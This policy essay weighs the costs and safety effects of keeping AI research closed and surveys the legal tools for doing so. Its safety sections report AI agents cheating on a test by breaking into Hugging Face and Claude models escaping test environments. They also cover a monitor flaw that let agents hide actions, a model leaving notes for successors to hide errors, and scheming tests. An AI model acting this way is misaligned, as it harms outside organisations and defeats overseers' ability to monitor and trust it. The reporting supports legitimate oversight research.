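All these percentages compare a restricted group with a less restricted one, so adding them up would overstate the total loss. A geneticist who gave up on a Celera gene may have worked on a public one instead. The comparison then counts the move twice, as a loss for the Celera genes and a gain for the others, even though the amount of research hasn't changed. The 20 to 30% figure is therefore better evidence that restrictions redirect research than that they reduce the total by that much.

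The leading AI companies already withhold much of their work, whereas science before 1914 was unusually international and most American inventors in 1940 expected to publish their patents. Ordering a company not to publish something it would have withheld anyway does little harm to innovation, but the harm is much greater if the order also covers universities and developers of open-weight models. An estimate should therefore begin with what developers publish now.

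Listing what developers released with each major model is a better way to measure how much they share than counting papers, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and leave out the methods behind its best model. For example, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights and training methods of its R1 model in January 2025, but not the training data.

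Closing a finding that is useful only in very large training runs does less harm to innovation, because compute is concentrated and few outsiders could have built on the finding. Closing weights, however, affects people who can't afford a training run of their own. The evidence on Gross's small firms and on new entrants in mouse research suggests that these people would lose the most. A consultation could easily overlook them, since the large developers may not mind the closure. Gross points out that established firms can gain from secrecy if it holds back their competitors.

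The damage after 1914 came from each side losing access to the other's research. If the United States withheld its own research but American researchers could still read everyone else's, they would avoid much of what happened to the biochemists. They would lose that access if other countries retaliated or if Washington restricted the use of foreign models. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the loss could be substantial.

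None of these episodes involved rationing equipment that researchers need, so they are a weak guide to the cost of chip controls. Moonshot AI expects its releases to come half as often without overseas computing, but that is one company's forecast, and American officials would count the loss as a success. Anyone estimating the cost of a control on foreigners has to decide whether lost foreign research counts, and whether American researchers would have learned from it.

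### What open-weight models contribute to research

Besides retraining a model, researchers who have its weights can study its internal workings and keep a fixed copy, so that others can repeat their experiments years later. Customers of a hosted model depend on the developer for both, and lose access when the developer retires the model.

Plenty of evidence shows that people use open models. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* reports that the number of individual contributors to generative AI projects grew by 148% in 2023, and that a growing number of organisations specialise in adapting other people's models, for example by compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. Some open projects are also scientifically strong. Boltz-1, a model that MIT researchers released with its training data, matched the best systems for predicting the structure of biological molecules.

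These facts don't show how much research would be lost if the weights were no longer available. Contributor numbers measure activity, and some contributors would have managed with a hosted model. A better test would copy the mouse study by comparing research on models whose weights became available with research on similar models that stayed available only through an API. It should count new researchers and new topics as well as papers, because an API may be good enough for established laboratories and common questions.

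The cost of restricting models depends partly on whether researchers have substitutes. Suppose researchers write 1,000 papers a year using American open-weight models, and a new rule puts these models under restrictions like Celera's. If the effect were the same as for genes, 200 to 300 papers would be at risk. If three quarters of those papers could be written with Chinese models instead, the loss would fall to between 50 and 75. If the rule also barred researchers from using Chinese models, the loss would return to 200 to 300. The 20 to 30% comes from evidence, but the 1,000 papers and the three quarters are assumptions. A full ban on access could well have a larger effect than Celera's licences did.

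### A checklist of costs

An official proposing a closure should estimate the following.

1. **Newly closed work.** List what developers would have published without the rule. Leave out what they already withhold.
2. **Lost follow-on work.** Find out who uses the research now and what they would do without it. Count small firms and newcomers separately from large developers.
3. **Substitutes.** Estimate how soon users could get something as good elsewhere, and whether the rule would allow it. Subtract work that would move to another model or topic.
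4. **Duplication.** Estimate how many laboratories would repeat the hidden work, and what each would spend.
5. **Uncorrected errors.** Identify who outside the project now checks such results, and whether anyone inside would replace them.
6. **Lost incentives.** Check whether the developer could still sell its product, and to whom. If it couldn't, estimate how much research it would drop and what compensation would prevent that.
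7. **Lost foreign knowledge.** List the foreign research, models and collaborators that domestic researchers depend on, and estimate how much of this they would lose if other countries responded in kind.
8. **Duration.** Estimate the cost for the time the rule is likely to last, plus any loss that remains afterwards. During the war, one agency's recommendation was enough to make an invention secret, but all four reviewing agencies had to agree to release it early. A rule with the same imbalance will probably last longer than its sponsors expect.

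## Weighing the effects on safety

Closure prevents some safety research. Outsiders can't find the faults in a model they can't use, and its developer may miss them. But closure may also give a careful developer time to fix faults before a less careful competitor catches up. Its effect on safety therefore depends on how developers use the extra time and whether they let outsiders test their models.

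### Fewer actors and a longer lead

Each extra group with a dangerous capability might misuse it or lose control of it. Bostrom imagines an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and too expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make one, he expects somebody would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, as blackmail or in a war.

Bostrom is sceptical that many AI systems of similar ability would keep each other in check. Several systems would not necessarily serve human interests any better than one, and openness makes it easier for laboratories to use the same code, so their systems could all have the same flaw.

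In his racing argument, he adds that closure provides more time. The argument concerns future AI that matches or surpasses humans in general ability, and the problem of making such systems do what their designers intend, which he calls the control problem.

1. Openness gives all developers the same algorithms, and perhaps the same code. They then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them work near the frontier and the leader's margin shrinks.
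2. Some safety work may have to wait until the system is nearly complete, because the controls depend on its details. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months.
3. Controls may also make the system less effective. In his example, a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.
4. In a close race, a leader that does the extra work or accepts the slower system loses its lead.
5. The more competitors there are close behind, the likelier it is that one of them will go ahead without adequate controls, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

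Closure works against the first step, because leads should be longer if developers have to make more of the discoveries themselves. A leader can then stop to finish the controls, or use a slower system while it looks for a better method or negotiates with the other developers.

The number of competitors can matter a lot. If each has a one in ten chance of going ahead unsafely, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten.

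The length of the lead matters mainly relative to how long the safety work takes. If the controls take six months, extending a lead from five months to seven lets the leader finish them without falling behind, but extending it from two months to four doesn't. Bostrom's six months is only a supposition, so an official who relies on this argument needs an estimate of how long the safety work would take.

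### When a longer lead does not buy caution

The relevant lead is over the nearest capable rival, but the measured lags of four to seven months compare the best closed models with open-weight ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep the weights of their leading models from each other, so a ban on publishing weights would do little to lengthen any one company's lead over the other two. Openness would not remove a lead based on better chips.

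Closure can also come too early. Bostrom accepts that if the critical systems are still far off, the research developers could publish today will probably have spread by the time they are built, whatever the policy. Withholding it would then lose the benefits of openness without any gain in the race. Anyone who uses the racing argument to justify closure now should therefore state their assumption that such systems are near.

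Even a company with a lead may not use the extra time to be more cautious. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people, most of them AI researchers, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One, a startup founder, said that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Another thought that companies would get more value from using their best models for their own research, where $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A company that does this is using its lead to get further ahead.

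Secrecy may also lead a cautious developer to think it has no time to spare, because it can't see how far behind its competitors are. But Bostrom cites a simple model by Armstrong and colleagues in which openness about capabilities makes the race worse and lowers the chance of solving the control problem.

Competitors, including rival states, may themselves become less careful if closure convinces them that they won't share in the benefits.

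A long lead also has a political drawback, because it makes it more likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom still tentatively judges that a closer race increases the risk to humanity's survival, mainly because the leader can no longer slow down without being overtaken. That judgement supports closure only if the leader would slow down when it could.

### Faults that outsiders find

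Secrecy keeps outsiders from helping with either a system's performance or its safety, but Bostrom gives two reasons why safety may suffer more. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking distorts their view of its safety more than their view of its performance. And because safety benefits everyone, outsiders may devote a larger share of their effort to it than the developer would. An exceptionally conscientious developer might do better alone, but Bostrom warns that most groups will believe they are exceptionally conscientious.

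An exercise at OpenAI gives some support to the first reason. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

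Some failures come to light without inspectors. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Hugging Face, an outside company, could examine the evidence itself. Outsiders would have no such evidence if agents misbehaved only on their developer's own computers. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

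### Models that only the developer uses

Companies use their models internally before they sell them, and may never sell some of them. Keeping a model in-house protects a company's lead better than releasing it to customers, because competitors can't train on its answers. It also makes the model harder to check. If the model has a hidden fault and helps to design the next one, it may pass the fault on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a possible early sign of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. The public knows about this because OpenAI chose to publish it.

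Field and colleagues asked their interviewees whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. The abstract reports a looser expectation, held by 17 of 25, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

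The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. People in ten interviews mentioned scarce computing power, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and do research at the same time. People in six raised security or the risk that capabilities would spread. The reasons against expecting secrecy were that companies need the revenue, mentioned in ten interviews, and that the government might intervene, mentioned in seven. Some people expected companies to compromise by selling weaker versions and keeping the full model to themselves.

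These numbers do not represent the whole field. The interviewers invited 182 people, recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through contacts and recommendations, and used an AI model to sort the answers. They also held the interviews before the events of 2026. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly built stronger systems than they have released, but they still sell very capable models. So far this looks more like the compromise than complete secrecy.

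A company that keeps a model in-house can be exercising the caution called for in the racing argument. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4. But a company could also use those months to build its next model, and outsiders couldn't tell which it was doing.

Testing before release only partly solves this. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* explains that outside teams have tested early versions of its models before deployment since GPT-4, and that the tests of GPT-5 covered areas including deception and hacking. But a test scheduled around a product launch may come only after months of internal use, and may never happen if the company doesn't launch the model.

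METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of individual releases. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically. Readers learned more than they otherwise would have, but the companies had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed.

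### Publishing safety work alone

A developer could publish its safety research and withhold the rest. Bostrom expects safety research to be fairly open anyway, so he thinks publishing everything could speed up other AI research more than safety research, leaving less time to solve the control problem. Publishing only the safety research avoids this, if it can be separated from the rest.

Developers can publish test methods and descriptions of faults without releasing a model's weights, as OpenAI did with *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). In it, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, described tests for scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. OpenAI then trained versions of two models to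 read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

But outsiders can't fully check such a result. OpenAI warned that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests. To investigate this, an independent researcher might repeat the training with changes, which requires the weights or the company's permission, or look for signs of test recognition inside the model, which requires access to its internals.

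Three kinds of safety work are harder to separate from the rest.

- **Training methods.** A method that makes a model follow rules more reliably may also make it a better product, so publishing it could help competitors.
- **Evidence from training.** To judge whether training rewards deception, a reviewer needs the training data and intermediate versions of the model. These could also help a competitor. A person who knows of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that trade secrets and safety evidence can overlap, which leads to disputes and redactions. The account is in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.
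- **Weaknesses in safeguards.** A detailed account of how to evade a monitor is useful to anyone who wants to evade it. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their findings and published only a broad summary.

Researchers can usually publish the last kind once the developer has fixed the problem, as they do with software flaws. The second kind is the hardest to handle, because the evidence stays sensitive and the public can't judge the conclusion without it.

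Independent researchers can still do a lot without weights, such as comparing how hosted models behave, looking for requests that defeat their safeguards, and repeating published tests. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well on tests of whether users could get round their built-in safeguards. Both companies first relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Ordinary customers don't get these safeguards relaxed, so they may be unable to tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is stopping its answers.

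Researchers who need to study a model's internals can use an open-weight model instead of a closed one. This will reveal general problems, but it can't show whether a particular closed model has them. A closure that also covered open-weight models would remove this substitute.

### Inspection without openness

A developer can also show a few outsiders information it keeps from everyone else. If this works, the public learns whether the system is safe without competitors learning much about how to build it.

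METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, and METR is now examining incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models escaped test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. Tom's Guide reports that METR's proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. Investigators can use these methods to find out why something went wrong, but only after somebody has noticed the problem.

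Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, might find problems earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised them "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Negotiations over the details went less smoothly. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it seeks only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve whole reports.

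Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not seem to meet that standard.

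OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look at OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

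Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News reports they will see relevant code, data and training results, but only for agreed questions, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest others.

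Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In both cases, Apollo may tell readers what is missing and how that limits its conclusions. This improves on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

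Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, agrees. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

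Limits on conversations with employees matter because employees can point inspectors to problems the inspectors wouldn't think to look for. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

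Even with full access, inspectors might miss a great deal. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to draw conclusions from test results about settings that weren't tested. Widespread public use covers far more settings than six people can in four months, but it exposes the public to whatever goes wrong.

A government that closes off a model could make inspection a condition, and would not have to accept the terms companies have offered so far. It could choose and fund the inspectors itself, extend inspections to models the company never releases, and protect employees who speak to inspectors. It should also let inspectors disclose what they were refused, especially if the government runs the project and would be the one refusing.

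## Withholding and classifying research findings

A government can restrict only the findings it knows about, and researchers usually decide whether to publish before any official sees the work. The first chance to withhold a finding is therefore the review that a laboratory or conference carries out before release.

### Review before publication

Company researchers typically need managers' approval to publish, and managers can clear a draft, ask for cuts, delay it or reject it. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, made approval harder to get, according to seven current and former scientists there who spoke to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relay the newspaper's report. Researchers often had to convince several staff members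 that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine the company today publishing its 2017 transformer research, which introduced the design behind most current language models.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind defends itself by saying that researchers now waste less effort because they learn early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

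This kind of review protects Google's commercial position, so it is a poor guide to what security requires. A company worries about methods that would improve a competitor's product, while a security reviewer should ask who could misuse a finding and would not otherwise get it. Commercial and security reviews would sometimes block the same paper, but a comparison that shows Gemini's weaknesses would rarely help an attacker, and withholding it hurts customers.

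Conferences also review papers for possible harm, but often too late to withhold a finding. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors since 2020 to consider the harm their work could do, and its reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers. Many authors post a public draft before the conference decides. If it then rejects the paper, the authors lose some prestige, but the finding is already public.

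### The physicists of 1939–40

Scientists have also withheld work for security reasons before any government told them to. After the discovery of nuclear fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and in early 1939 he asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing fission research. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons fission releases, a number that anyone planning a chain reaction needed to know.

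Szilard had more success the following year. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002), a history of government secrecy, describes several important papers that physicists withheld, starting in about February 1940. Probably the most important reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, so they rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Quist claims only that the German programme might have gone very differently if the paper had been published.

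The carbon measurement was unusually valuable to withhold because competent rivals had tried to find the answer themselves and failed. AI developers seldom know whether a rival is stuck on a problem they have solved. Withholding research can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing research on fission, concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

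The physicists had a common enemy and were few enough for Szilard to approach personally. There are far more AI researchers, and they work for companies that compete with each other, so a refusal like Joliot-Curie's is much more likely. Quist also thinks the wartime project made peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists, because so many leading academics had worked on it in secret.

### Publishing results from a closed model

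A developer can also publish a system's findings without releasing the system. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced on 6 October 2026 that the company was releasing new results from an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that there were 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. The company said it was working towards releasing the model but gave no date.

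Mathematics suits this arrangement because a proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, so a reader can check it without knowing who or what wrote it. OpenAI also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the translations covered about 42% of the main results. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it has since revised fourteen others.

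Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account of how the model produced the proofs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI published average computing costs and some summaries of the model's reasoning. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

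Mathematicians can therefore build on the finished proofs, but they can't ask the model their own questions. Researchers in most other fields would lose more. To check a claimed improvement in AI training, for example, researchers need the method and enough compute to do some training with it.

### Classifying government work

The US government has several ways to stop researchers from publishing. The oldest is to classify the information, which makes disclosing it without permission an offence or a breach of contract. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. They must also be able to identify the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The order rules out classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

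Officials can therefore classify AI research that a government laboratory does or that a company does under a defence contract. They can't use the order to classify what a company discovers with its own money. People who receive security clearances also agree to show certain later writings to the government before publishing them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld such an agreement between the CIA and a former officer. Critics say lower courts have since given these agreements very little scrutiny.

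Prepublication review can go badly even for people it plainly covers. James Doyle, a political scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, had an article cleared for publication, but officials then said it contained classified information. He later lost his job. Charles Ferguson, president of the Federation of American Scientists, objected in the federation's *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity* that two reviewers should not be able to reach opposite conclusions about the same manuscript. Reviewers of AI research would have less experience to draw on, so they would probably disagree more often.

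### Born-secret data

Most information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The main exception is nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act makes information "restricted data" from the moment it exists if it concerns the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, or the use of that material to generate energy. It stays secret until officials declassify it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that this rule applies regardless of who created the information or how. A private citizen can therefore create a secret without ever having seen a classified document.

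The centre's researchers think the Act may well apply to AI models. For example, if a chatbot worked out a nuclear weapon design, the design could be restricted data even if no government scientist was involved. But the Act covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a better method of training the chatbot.

Even some nuclear research starts out unclassified. Under Energy Department procedures cited in an encyclopedia article hosted by PrivacyTools, scientists may work openly on newer methods of separating isotopes until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. A similar threshold would suit AI research better than classifying it from the start, because most training research looks harmless at first. Scientists would still need to know where the threshold was. In the early years of the American nuclear programme, the government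 declassified little, and researchers often couldn't tell what they were allowed to publish.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the government's power to issue the kind of order whose wartime costs Gross measured. It applies to US patent applications. If the head of an interested agency thinks publishing the invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can go to prison for up to two years, and one who complies can claim compensation.

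According to the Federal Register notice, a secrecy order lasts a year but agencies can renew it. Federation of American Scientists (2017) found that they renewed most orders year after year. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures, lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted only 40, or about one in 150 of those in effect at the start. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored nearly four fifths of the new orders. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, but it is a weak source. None of these figures show how many orders concern AI.

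Most secrecy orders apply to inventions the government itself sponsored, so the government is mainly silencing itself, as the Federation of American Scientists puts it. Orders on private inventors without government support are called "John Doe" orders. There were 25 of these in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024, and *Your patent sucks* gives 18 for 2025. John Doe orders look most like censorship, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no court challenge to one on free-speech grounds.

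A company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. AI companies often have good reason not to apply, because a patent would reveal their method and they would struggle to detect infringement inside a competitor's data centre. If an academic posts a paper before applying, a secrecy order would also come too late to keep the work secret.

### Export controls and fundamental research

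The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses, also cover technical knowledge. A company may need a licence to email a technical method abroad or to explain it to a foreign employee in California. The rules treat the explanation as an export to the employee's country, known as a deemed export. The deemed export rule does not apply to US permanent residents. Whether a method needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it there.

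The regulations don't cover most published technology. Technology counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. Sending a manuscript to co-authors or journal reviewers is also exempt if the author intends to publish it. Researchers generally don't need a licence to publish a method, even if they would have needed one to send it to a single foreign company before publication.

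A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. A university can therefore let foreign students work on such research without deemed-export licences. It can lose the exclusion by signing a contract that lets the sponsor forbid publication, but the contract may allow a short review to remove the sponsor's confidential information or protect patent rights.

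The Reagan administration set out the underlying policy in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Results of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government is to use classification. Agencies should decide before awarding a grant whether the work needs to be classified, and review it periodically afterwards. They may restrict unclassified work only if a statute provides for it. The policy excludes proprietary research, so it doesn't cover most of what a frontier AI company does.

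Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive in 2001. But a president could replace it without asking Congress, and the Commerce Department could amend its own exclusions through new regulations. The Constitution gives researchers firmer protection.

### Prior restraint

The First Amendment bars laws that abridge the freedom of speech. US courts presume that prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it, are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

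*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on how American courts might treat AI regulation, uses Justice Stewart's words as the test for classifying AI research. Only one other justice joined his opinion, so a future court might word the test differently, though it would probably still demand strong evidence. The case also shows that the government has to go to court and win to stop a newspaper from publishing classified material.

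The US government once won a court order to stop publication of an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written it for The Progressive, a political magazine, which planned to publish it in 1979. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the government argued that even public facts could become secret once somebody had collected and combined them. Judge Robert Warren stopped publication on 26 March. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

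Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide to building a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. In June, when the magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to reconsider, he restated his view that the injunction would have been justified even without the Atomic Energy Act.

The information stayed secret for less than six months. In September another newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much of it, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ever ruled on Warren's decision, so it does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

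A later group of cases concerned encryption software, which the government's export rules then treated as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also sided with him, but did not extend its reasoning to object code, the form a machine runs. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code has First Amendment protection, though it said courts should consider what the code can do.

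A research paper should have stronger legal protection than a program, because it explains ideas to people rather than running on a machine. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research in universities and probably in companies, though perhaps less strongly in companies. They point out that courts have often upheld limits on software because of what it does. For example, one court allowed the prosecution of an engineer for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. A government would therefore find it easier to restrict a working training program than a paper describing the same method.

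### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher suggest using the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for an AI law. The law would let an agency classify sensitive AI research even if the government had neither funded nor ordered it. They argue that no agency has this power today, and that courts would expect Congress to grant it explicitly because the question is so important. They also want the law to include provisions that justify stopping publication. Such a restriction could survive in court if the government could show that a paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

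Publishing some papers would certainly cause irreparable danger, since nobody can take back a published method, but it is harder to show that the danger would be direct. If a researcher found a way to train a frontier model with half the usual compute, a reader who wanted to misuse it would still need the remaining compute, a team of engineers, a successful training run and a harmful use for the model. Warren accepted a similar chain of steps in the Progressive case, but everybody already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

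The biggest problem is showing that the harm would be immediate. If a rival's computing power doubles every six months, a finding that halves the compute it needs for its next model brings that model forward by six months. Six months may matter a great deal to a defence planner, but the harm would come months after publication, and nobody could tell a court exactly what the rival would do with the time. Mark and Scher themselves find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

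They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction on the relevant scale. The government could now offer better evidence that AI can do harm, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the working attacks on Firefox. These incidents show what particular models and agents can do, but not that publishing a particular paper would cause a similar incident, which the government would need to prove. It would have a much stronger case against a paper containing instructions for an immediate attack on a power grid than against one on efficient training.

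The government's case would be weaker still if other laboratories were likely to publish the same method within a few months. The government might also have to reveal sensitive information to prove its case, and Mark and Scher say prosecutors already avoid some leak trials for this reason. Warren did, however, hear part of the Progressive case in private.

A broad law would also be hard to obey. Nuclear weapons depend on materials that few people can get, but much AI research consists of ordinary mathematics and programming on widely available computers. If all work on training efficiency were legally secret from the moment it was created, a student could break the law by improving a training method for homework. Mark and Scher acknowledge that enforcing such secrecy would be extremely difficult.

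An agency might also be too slow to define the secret more narrowly. Under the ordinary procedure, a major new rule can need two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Together these can take seven or eight months, longer than open-weight models typically take to catch up with closed ones. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps, and existing exceptions for military matters and emergencies might already apply. But an exemption would remove the public comment period, when researchers could point out that a definition was too broad.

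The argument is therefore right about what the government would have to prove, but it offers little support for classifying AI research as a whole. A narrow law covering research shown to pose a specific danger might survive in court. The government could also avoid most of the difficulty by getting consent in advance. A company that accepts a classified contract agrees to secrecy before it makes the discovery, and courts have been much more willing to enforce such agreements.

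### One discovery, three finders

Suppose that in late 2026 someone in the United States finds a method that halves training compute. In the first case, a private company with no government contract finds it and keeps it to itself. In the second, a university team with an unclassified federal grant finds it and plans to publish. In the third, a foreign student at the university, who is on a student visa, finds it alone and without government funding, and also wants to publish.

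| Tool | Private company | University team | Foreign student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Does not apply | Possible if the government owns or controls the results, but normally decided before the grant | Does not apply |
| Atomic Energy Act | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
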